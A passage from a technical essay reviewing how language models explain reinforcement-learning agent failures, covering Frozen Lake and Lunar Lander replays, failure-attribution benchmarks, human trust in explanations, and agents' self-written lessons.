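| Between the holes | Down | 2/3 | 38/51 (75%) |

At the left edge, pressing "right" was a mistake that raised the probability of failure by 27 percentage points. Between the holes, pressing "left" was one of the two best choices. It can send the agent into only one hole, because any slip takes it up or down onto safe ice, whereas pressing "up" or "down" can send it into either hole.

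A fluent explanation can easily miss this difference. Suppose a model wrote, "The agent moved directly towards an adjacent hole. It should have gone down to the safe tile." This fits both logs. In the fall at the left edge, the agent's action was bad, but going down would have been just as risky. In the fall between the holes, the agent's action was the best available, and going down would have doubled the immediate risk.

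Language models seem to identify dangerous actions more easily than good ones on the Frozen Lake map. In Gross and Spieker's main test, Gemma 4 31B named a worst action in 90% of the cases on this map and Qwen3.5 in 70%, but each named a best action in only 55%. These percentages are rough because the map has few tiles.

The agent that fell between the holes may still have made a mistake earlier, depending on how it got there. If it came from the tile above, it could have stayed out of the gap by pressing "up" against the edge of the map. Any other action there has a one-in-three chance of entering the gap and raises the probability of eventual failure from 18% to 27%. If the agent came from the tile below, it may have played perfectly, because the best action there is "left", which can slip upwards into the gap, and every other action risks a fall into the hole on the right.

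An explainer given only the last two states, as in Suntharamoorthy and colleagues' short prompt, couldn't tell these histories apart. The prompt also calls for "specific factors that contributed to this failure", which encourages a model to find fault with something. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) handles this better. Its prompt for labeling mistakes in simulated science tasks allows the answer that "no single action caused a fixable pitfall" when the failure came from noise in the environment.

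### Why each replay needs new luck

In the printed failure, the agent pressed "right" and moved right, so the ice didn't deflect it. If the ice had also not deflected it after pressing "down", the agent would have moved down safely. "It should have gone down" is therefore true of this episode in hindsight, but useless as advice, because "down" and "right" are equally risky.

Replaying the episode with the same random slips would also make the agent between the holes seem at fault for pressing "left", which moved it left into a hole. Pressing "up" or "down" would have saved it in that replay, although both were worse choices. The replays should therefore draw new random slips each time, so that they measure how risky an action was rather than how it happened to turn out.

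### One bad action or a bad rule

The table above assumes best play after the tested action. In the definition of $\Delta_t$, the agent instead continues with its own policy, which can change the result a lot. A trained deep Q-network normally picks the same action each time it is in the same state, so an agent that presses "right" beside the hole will press "right" again whenever it returns to that tile.

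Suppose the policy has this one fault and plays perfectly everywhere else. Starting from the tile beside the hole, its probability of failure is:

| Action on this tile | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| "Right" every time | 67/81 (83%) |
| "Left" once, then "right" on every return | 187/243 (77%) |
| "Left" every time | 3/17 (18%) |

Replacing one action lowers the probability of failure by 6 percentage points, while replacing the rule lowers it by 65. A researcher who tested only single actions might conclude that pressing "right" hardly mattered, even though it accounts for most of this agent's failures.

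The test has to match the explanation. A researcher can test "it pressed right at step 12" by changing that one action, but "it presses right whenever it is beside this hole" is a claim about the policy, so the researcher should change the action in every such state. A claim about the policy is usually more useful to a developer, who wants to know what to fix in training.

### Safer actions for a cleaning robot

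Language models can also suggest the replacement actions. In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, GPT-4-turbo did this for a cleaning robot that also had to change rooms and recharge its battery. The researchers first calculated how likely the robot's policy was to end in each of four kinds of failure. For each state in which the policy's action led directly to a failure, they asked GPT-4-turbo to explain what had gone wrong and suggest a better action. They then forced the policy to take the suggested actions and recalculated the probabilities.

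They described the environment to the model either in ordinary English or in PRISM code. As a baseline, they replaced the policy's action with its own second choice, without using a language model:

| Failure | Original policy | Model, English description | Model, PRISM code | Policy's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charging wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
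| Changing rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idling wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

The researchers call the results with PRISM code poor, but the two descriptions gave very different results only for idling, where the suggestions based on the code more than doubled the probability of failure.

If changing an action prevents a failure, the original action mattered, but the reason given for the change may still be wrong. When an action leads directly to a failure, many other actions may avoid it. For three of the four failures, the policy's second choice, which came with no explanation, worked as well as the model's suggestion.

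The energy result is stronger evidence in the model's favor. The second choice made matters worse in that case, so simply doing something different wasn't enough to avoid the failure. Memory can't explain the success either, because the environment is private. But a model could still have recommended recharging because battery-powered robots generally need it, without working out why this one ran out of power.

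The researchers also read the first 44 explanations of energy failures and judged both the explanation and the suggested action sensible in about three quarters of cases. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. If they are right, the explanation or the action was wrong in about a quarter of cases, yet the suggestions as a whole cut the probability of failure by a third. An improvement across many states therefore doesn't show that any single explanation is correct.

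Measuring one kind of failure at a time can also make a bad suggestion look good. Episodes in this environment end when the robot collides with something, runs out of energy or cleans a room that is already clean. An action that caused a collision would therefore lower the probability of running out of energy. The paper doesn't report whether other failures became more common after the changes, so the probability of any failure would be a safer measure.

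Another limit is that the method changes only the last action before a failure, while a battery may run out because of decisions made long before. The result also depended on the prompt's wording. A description written for energy failures lowered the probability to 0.265, compared with 0.406 for the general description in the table.

### Finding the step without a replay

Most research on locating decisive steps concerns language-model agents, which search the web, write code or use other software. Researchers usually call the problem failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive step.

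The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and even the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 weren't reliable enough for practical use. Those models are now old, and newer methods have done better.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network only on successful runs. A language model reads each log and represents every step $t$ as a vector $h_t$. The network learns to reconstruct the sequence of vectors in 100 successful runs. In a failed run, the score of step $t$ is

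$$e_t = \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{h}_t$ is the network's reconstruction. A high score means that the step doesn't look like part of a successful run. Yeh and colleagues report that this method beat prompted language models, including GPT-5, and ran 200 to 5,000 times faster.

But the strangest step may not be the one where the agent went wrong. In one Who&When log, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent the following steps trying to recover. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination, because later steps inherit the mistake and may look worse than the mistake did.

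Their method, SOAP, starts from failed runs whose decisive steps are unknown. Most steps even in a failed run are ordinary, so it gives a high score $S_i$ to a step whose vector fits the common patterns poorly. It then passes some of the suspicion backwards:

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma B_i.$$

Here $B_i$ is a weighted average of the scores of later steps, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much this average counts. A later step gets more weight if the language model attends more to step $i$ while processing that later step. An early step can therefore rank first if many strange steps seem to depend on it.

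The table shows how often each of four methods picked the labelled step in Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' comparison. ErrorProbe has one model propose a diagnosis and another verify it.

| Method | Language model | Who&When, automatically built systems | Who&When, hand-built systems | CORRECT-Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt | GPT-4o | 15% | 7% | 28% |
| ErrorProbe | GPT-4o | 39% | 22% | 60% |
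| Trained on successful runs | Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | 10% | 57% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 34% | 62% |

SOAP did best on all three sets, but it still missed the labelled step in more than half of the Who&When logs. The hand-built set has only 58 logs, half of them used for testing, so its figures are imprecise. The researchers also used step labels from a fifth of each set to choose SOAP's settings, so the method isn't entirely free of them. GPT-4o is an old model, so the table doesn't show how well the strongest current models can find a decisive step.

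The method trained on successful runs does much worse in this table than Yeh and colleagues' own results suggest. They used it to find all the steps that contributed to a failure and scored the whole set, while this comparison scores only whether its top-ranked step matches a single labelled step.

### Labels that nobody can verify

The labels are open to doubt. Who&When defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have made the task succeed. Yeh and colleagues object that annotators can't verify this, because they don't have a perfect replacement for the faulty step and can't rerun the task from that point. They also point out that several errors may cause a failure together, so correcting any one of them might not help. Their definition therefore requires only that a step contain an error that nobody corrected later and that contributed to the failure. Annotators can apply it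 by reading the record, but they still have to judge whether the error contributed.

Replaying a failed run can check a stated cause directly. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system based on this idea. For each step of the run, a language model proposes three small corrections, and the system applies each one and works out what would have followed. The step gets a Causal Responsibility Score of 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

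CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. However, it could re-execute the corrected run only for MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks. For the mathematics, web search and medical questions, it predicted the outcome instead, so most of the reported repairs rest on predictions. On MBPP, it repaired 201 of 488 failures, or 41%. Self-Refine, which lets the model criticise and rewrite its answer without looking for a decisive step, repaired 80%, though with larger changes. A high repair rate is therefore weak evidence that a system has found the cause. (The paper's counts for CausalFlow on MBPP also don't add up, since it lists 523 passes and 488 failures among 947 tasks.)

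The score would work badly in an environment with chance. Imagine an agent that plays Frozen Lake perfectly but has bad luck and falls into a hole. If a researcher restarts the episode from the first step three times, the agent will reach the goal at least once with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{17}\right)^3 = 99.5\%.$$

The first step would almost certainly get a score of 1, although the agent made no mistake there. $\Delta_t$ avoids this problem by subtracting the result of rerunning the original action.

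Many language-model agents' runs are hard to replay. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), a review of agent testing, notes that repeated runs of the same task can take different steps and that current testing frameworks offer little support for reproducing a failure. An agent may also have changed a website or a database in ways that nobody can undo.

A reinforcement learning simulator removes most of these obstacles. Lunar Lander has only four actions, so the researcher can try every alternative at a step and doesn't need an expert to supply the right one. She can restart the episode as often as she likes without changing anything outside the simulator. But she must restore the simulator's complete internal state, which may include more than the eight logged numbers. Errors that jointly cause a failure remain a problem, because testing every pair of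 replacements in a 50-step log would take about 11,000 comparisons, compared with 150 for single replacements.

### Simulating a trace is easier than naming its cause

*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model that can work out what follows from each action can also find the cause of an outcome by reasoning alone. It gave models the complete rules of a small machine that reads inputs, changes state and produces outputs. One task was to work out the states and outputs for a given series of inputs. The other was to name the inputs that were necessary for a particular output.

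A program that reviews code changes might put a change on hold whenever no reviewer has approved it, whether or not the tests pass. If the tests passed but nobody approved the change, the missing approval caused the hold. A model that lists both the test result and the missing approval has described the situation correctly but has included an input that made no difference.

A set of inputs is sufficient for an output if keeping those inputs fixed guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is a minimal cause if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. A program can find such sets by changing inputs and rerunning the machine.

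DeepSeek-R1 simulated 96% of steps correctly but identified the necessary inputs for only 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83% on simulation and 33% on identifying necessary inputs in steps that had at least one. Across the models, more than 94% of the errors in naming causes came from listing unnecessary inputs. The prompts stated the exact criterion, so vague instructions can't explain these errors. Holzer and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, so the models may be somewhat better than their scores.

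Explanations of failures often list several problems without showing which ones caused the failure. "The lander was too fast, tilted and off-centre" may be accurate on every point even if only the tilt mattered. To test the points separately, a researcher can correct only the speed in the simulator, then only the tilt, and count the crashes in each case.

This definition doesn't fit slippery ice well, because a fall depends on chance as well as on the agent's actions. Pressing "right" beside the hole leads to an immediate fall only one time in three, so the action isn't sufficient for the fall. Holzer and colleagues used only machines with no randomness. Fine-tuning made their small models much better at naming causes, so the weakness isn't permanent, but the training data came from the same kind of machine as the test. When a policy has a simulator, it makes more sense for the language model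 to suggest possible causes and the simulator to test them.

### From language-model agents to trained policies

The accuracy figures for language-model agents don't apply to trained policies. An agent that searches the web logs text, including its reasoning and any error messages, which may help locate its mistake, while a lander's log contains only numbers and action names. Downstream contamination, in which an early mistake affects later steps, probably occurs in both. In the crash that Suntharamoorthy and colleagues print, the most striking state is the last one, with the craft tilted by 118 degrees, but the decisive mistake probably came earlier.

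A step in Lunar Lander lasts only a fiftieth of a second, whereas one step of a language-model agent may be a whole search or a piece of code. Replacing the action at one step in Lunar Lander will often make no measurable difference, even if the agent fired the wrong engine for a full second. The researcher should therefore replace the actions over a stretch of steps and then let the policy continue.

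For the printed crash, she could restore the craft at step 452, when it leaned by 29 degrees, and fire the side engine that corrects the lean for the next ten steps. If the policy then usually landed safely, its original actions after step 452 would have been decisive. If it still crashed, she could let a competent controller fly the rest of the way. If the controller landed safely, that would show that the position was recoverable but this policy couldn't handle it. If the controller crashed too, the cause would more likely lie before step 452, outside the 50 steps that the explaining model saw.

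An explanation can be scored in the same way if it names a step $\hat{t}$ and a better action $\hat{a}$. Its score is the share of the largest possible improvement that the suggested change achieves:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Delta_{\hat{t}}(\hat{a})}{\max_{t,\,a} \Delta_t(a)}.$$

If we consider only the last step of the printed Frozen Lake failure, "it should have gone left" scores 1 and "it should have gone down" scores 0, though a reader might find both equally convincing. The score is meaningless when the largest improvement is close to zero, as when the agent was just unlucky. The correct explanation is then that changing its actions would not have helped.

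Some explanations, such as "it lost control", name no action, so they can't be tested until someone asks the model which actions caused the loss of control and what the agent should have done instead. A model can also pass the replay test from memory, since "correct the tilt earlier" is good advice for many crashing landers. The replay only checks whether the stated cause is real, so the altered logs described earlier are still needed to check whether the model got it from the record.

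## What follows for people and agents who act on these explanations?

Replaying a failure takes time, so developers will often act on an explanation that nobody has checked. Some language-model agents do the same when they write lessons from their own failed runs and apply those lessons in later tasks. The harm from a wrong explanation depends largely on whether the person or agent can notice the error.

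### Why people like written summaries

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes SySLLM, a method that has a language model summarise a trained policy. The summaries cover an agent's general behaviour instead of one failed episode, but the model still writes them from trajectories, so the same doubts apply.

In *SySLLM*, by Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, a program first turns each observation and action into plain English, for example that the agent faces a locked door. GPT-4-turbo then reads the log and a description of the task, and writes several summaries (ten in the 2025 version). A second model turns each summary into a vector, and the system picks one whose vector is a moderate distance from the average. Summaries close to the average tend to be general, and distant ones tend to be full of details. If the log is too long for one prompt, the model summarises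 it in parts and then summarises the summaries.

Admoni and colleagues applied this to seven agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and two in Crafter. For eight of the nine agents, three graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watched a 120-second video and wrote their own summaries. The model's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and the students accepted 84% of the model's points, with partial matches counting half.

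This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The model had 50 episodes of each MiniGrid agent, and nobody can confirm a claim about 50 episodes from two minutes of video. The students also knew the tasks, so they and the model could agree on things anyone would guess, for example that a trained agent avoids lava. One table in the paper lists the claim "Jumps gap consistently" beside a success rate of 100%, but a success rate can't confirm how an agent succeeded. Agents in MiniGrid can't jump, though the wording may be the researchers' shorthand.

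The best sign that the summaries depend on the record comes from three agents in Unlock, an environment where an agent must find a key and open a door. According to the summaries, the first agent turned towards the nearest key or door. The second, which could see only a 3×3 area, followed the wall on its right. The third, which acted at random, kept toggling doors and dropping keys. A model describing the usual behaviour in Unlock from memory would have written much the same summary for all three. But this is an easy version of the test, because the agents differ enormously and the random one almost never opened the door.

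Admoni and colleagues showed 192 people a video of an Unlock agent, followed by SySLLM's text and a reel of highlights chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an established method. Participants rated the text higher on all eight qualities in the questionnaire, including accuracy, and 75.5% of them preferred it to the reel.

In a second task, participants had to match a summary to the right agent, given three 20-second videos. They did better than chance with either kind of summary, but the text gave no significant advantage for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were significantly more confident in their answers but not significantly more accurate.

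So the preference shows that people find text easier to use than a reel of clips, but the study included no deliberately false summaries, so we don't know whether they would notice an inaccurate one. Their comments are a little worrying, because the reasons given in the text were guesses, as they are in any explanation written from a log. One participant was pleased that the text explained why the agent turned at odd moments, and another believed it had revealed the "code that the agent is using".

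Other studies come closer to measuring what a developer needs. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predict the agent's next move with and without an explanation, and they also look for invented details. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) sets out a randomised trial of whether explanations help people recognise what caused an agent's failure.

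### Fluent explanations of wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include wrong answers. They recruited high-school graduates and showed them DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but not enough to solve most of the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups, which saw different material alongside the answer. The third column follows from the paper's other figures:

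| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |

People were more willing to accept an answer when they saw an argument for it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Acceptance rose by 14 percentage points for right answers and 5 for wrong ones, so people did learn something, and Palod and colleagues' conclusion that such explanations persuade without informing is a bit too strong. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the margin of error on a difference is also around 14 points, and the 5-point rise could be chance. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted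 answers that were wrong, and by that measure people did worst with no explanation.

The more useful result is that people in even the best groups judged only 60% of the answers correctly, when guessing would have got them 50%. Arguments on both sides were the only material that clearly pointed people toward the right judgment for both kinds of answer, and they are easy to request.

Explanations can help much more when readers can check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with advice from an AI system. Explanations written by a language model raised agreement with correct advice from 63% to 89%, and the share of wrong advice that people overcame from 28% to 48%. An LSAT question contains the passage it asks about, so readers could probably check the explanation against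 the text. In a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations didn't increase over-reliance, and people often used the linked evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

A developer with a log can check a claim like "the craft tipped past 90 degrees" in seconds. To check "it should have gone down", she has to know how the ice works and do some arithmetic, which puts her in much the same position as the graduates with the physics problems. Unfortunately, she is more likely to act on claims about what the agent should have done.

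### Lessons that agents write for themselves

The model that writes an agent's lessons usually receives only a success or failure result for each run, so it has to guess which of many actions mattered. The lesson is therefore an untested explanation, and the agent may be its only reader.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, give an example from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. According to a stored rule, the task of looking at an object under a lamp ends once the lamp is on and the object is beside it. But in the run that the rule came from, a pencil lay next to the lit lamp for several turns, and the task ended only when the agent picked the pencil up. An agent that had solved one such task without the rule failed it when following the rule, because it switched on a lamp beside a vase and declared the task done.

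The WikiTrace system links lessons to the evidence behind them. For each run, a model writes a diagnosis and up to three lessons. The diagnosis covers the decisions that seemed to matter and the observations that support them. Each lesson links to the diagnosis and the full log, but not to a particular step, so the agent still has to find the relevant passage. It is prompted to do so when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

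Lee and colleagues tested this on eight sets of tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the linked lessons. They also measured regression, which is how often the agent failed at tasks it normally solved without memory. Regression was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the linked lessons.

Agents vary from run to run, so bad lessons don't account for all of the 6.5%. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed at 9.7% of the tasks it normally solved. So on average, even the unlinked lessons made the agent more reliable, and the links removed about a third of the remaining regression.

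That average hides some harm, so Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. It attributed 26 failures to wrong or inapplicable lessons when the lessons were unlinked, and 13 when they were linked. These counts are rough because they depend on a language model's reading of another model's reasoning.

Agents scored higher with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone in the two environments where Lee and colleagues compared them. But unlinked lessons from failures also caused the most regression, 9.3% in one environment and 9.4% in the other. Links lowered these rates to 7.1% and 8.9%. The second reduction is small, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a link lets an agent check a lesson but doesn't verify it. Rereading the log won't help if it doesn't record the cause of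 the failure.

### The pen that was already in the holder

*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests the lessons a model writes when the log doesn't establish the cause of a failure. GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot directly from camera images and rewrote its notes after each of up to 15 training episodes per task. The researchers then froze the notes. Across 510 new episodes, the robot succeeded 81.7% of the time with the notes, compared with 46.7% without them.

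In one task, the robot had to put a pen in a holder. It succeeded seven times in training. In four of those, the simulator reported success while the robot was making a small late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be standing in the holder. The adjustment may have helped, or the pen may have just needed a moment to settle. The model recommended such adjustments even though it wrote that "a late small intervention can precede success without proving its exact mechanism".

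With these notes, the robot placed the pen in 5 of 20 test episodes. We can't tell how many of the 15 failures the lesson caused. In a comparison on five of the pen scenes, the robot succeeded once without the notes and never with them, but five scenes are too few to show whether the notes made a difference. A replay that restores the scene just before the adjustment and keeps the arm still could show whether the lesson caused a failure.

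In 41 of the full test's 93 failures, at least a quarter of the robot's movements went to within a centimetre of a position stored in the notes. This isn't enough to show blind copying, because 27 of the 41 were in tasks where the objects always start in the same places, and successful episodes in those tasks copied even more. In a task about tightening a nut, more than half of the movements matched stored positions in all 14 successes and all 6 failures. The stored recipe was usually good, and the notes evidently didn't contain whatever separated the failures from the successes.

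Yao and colleagues also gave the notes to weaker models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate rose from 24% to 54% on a subset of the tests. Mistaken lessons can presumably spread between models just as easily.

### From famous environments to private ones

Most developers who want an explanation are working with something like a warehouse simulator or a trading system that isn't in any model's training data. Good results on a famous environment such as Lunar Lander can make a model look more reliable than it will be on their own systems.

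Suppose a model finds the real cause in the log for a share $r$ of failures, and gives a stock answer for the rest. If the stock answer is right with probability $q$, the model's accuracy is

$$A = r + (1 - r)\,q.$$

Suppose a model gets the cause of a failure from the log half the time and otherwise gives a stock answer from memory. In a famous environment where the stock answer is right 80% of the time, the model would score 90%. In a private system where the stock answer is right only 20% of the time, it would score 60%, even though it reads logs equally well. Users couldn't detect this drop from the fluency of its explanations.

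Lee and colleagues' results are weak evidence of this drop. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated phone and shopping apps, lessons without links raised the score by 11 points on tasks with apps from the training runs, but by only 1 point on tasks that required new apps. Lessons with links raised it by 14 and 3 points, respectively. These results are only loosely comparable because the tasks with new apps were also harder on average, and the lessons came from the agent's notes instead of its training text.

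On the other hand, a private system is rarely new in every respect. A warehouse robot is subject to the same mechanics as any other robot, and much private software consists of public libraries. Prior knowledge still applies there, which may be why GPT-4-turbo's suggestions helped the private cleaning robot.

The robot study also supports this view. On tasks that had both familiar and new layouts, GPT-6 Astra with its notes succeeded in 83% of episodes with familiar layouts and 88% with new ones. Without the notes, it had no experience of either group and succeeded in 74% and 63% of episodes, respectively. The new layouts were therefore probably harder, which makes the 88% more impressive. Lessons about the order of steps and how to recover from a slip applied wherever the objects were.

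But moving the objects around makes a task only slightly new. Private systems also depend on conventions and habits that nobody has written down. GPT-6 Astra, for example, nearly always closed the gripper fully when it lifted something, but its notes never mentioned this. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash often didn't squeeze the objects it was lifting, even when it had those notes.

A developer can supply some of the missing knowledge by putting the system's rules, units and sign conventions in the prompt. But she can't reliably tell the model how the system usually fails until she has studied some failures herself. Those failures are also the right ones to test the model on, because a score from Lunar Lander doesn't measure $q$ for her system.

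### How much checking is enough?

The amount of checking should depend on what happens if the explanation is wrong.

**For a first hypothesis**, it is enough to ask the model for the steps and values behind each claim and look them up. This takes one prompt and a few minutes, and a bad lead wastes perhaps an afternoon. The lookup catches invented details, but not a cause the model remembered and supported with real numbers. Asking for the best argument against the explanation is also worthwhile and takes one more model call. Agents with stored lessons can check them in a similar way if each lesson links to its source run. In WikiTrace, access to those runs raised the cost of each task by 17%.

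A developer who uses a model routinely, such as to sort every failed run by cause, should compare its answers with and without the log on a sample of failures from her own system. With 50 failures, two prompts and three repetitions, this takes 300 model calls, which cost little. Most of the work is finding the real causes, which takes 25 hours if each one takes half an hour. She can skip that step and only count how often the two answers agree, but high agreement may mean either that the model ignores the log or that most failures have the usual cause. She should repeat the comparison when she changes the model or the environment, and she can reuse the same 50 failures if only the model has changed.

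**Before changing a policy or making a safety claim**, she should replay the failure with the suspected action or rule changed. The cost depends almost entirely on the simulator. In the table, the Lunar Lander figures assume at most 1,000 steps per run. The robot figures use the typical length (14.3 minutes) and average token use (2.26 million) of a test episode in Yao and colleagues' study, and assume one run at a time:

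| Runs with each action | Largest margin of error | Lunar Lander | Robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 100,000 steps | 1 day, 0.2 billion tokens |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 2 million steps | 20 days, 4.5 billion tokens |

For Lunar Lander, there is little reason to skip the replay. For the robot, 50 runs with each action would be a sensible start, since they could reveal a large effect. Starting the replays halfway through an episode would make them shorter. An agent could use the same test before storing a lesson that will affect hundreds of later tasks. Yao and colleagues similarly propose validating each change to the notes before the agent keeps it.

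A successful replay supports a change to the policy, but the developer still needs to test the changed policy on new episodes and count every kind of failure. A safety claim needs even more evidence, because one replayed failure can't show how often others will occur, and a simulator can't show how the policy will behave where the real machine differs from it. If there is no simulator, the developer can try the change in a limited trial with a person ready to intervene. Until then, the explanation is only a hypothesis, and she shouldn't cite it as evidence of safety.
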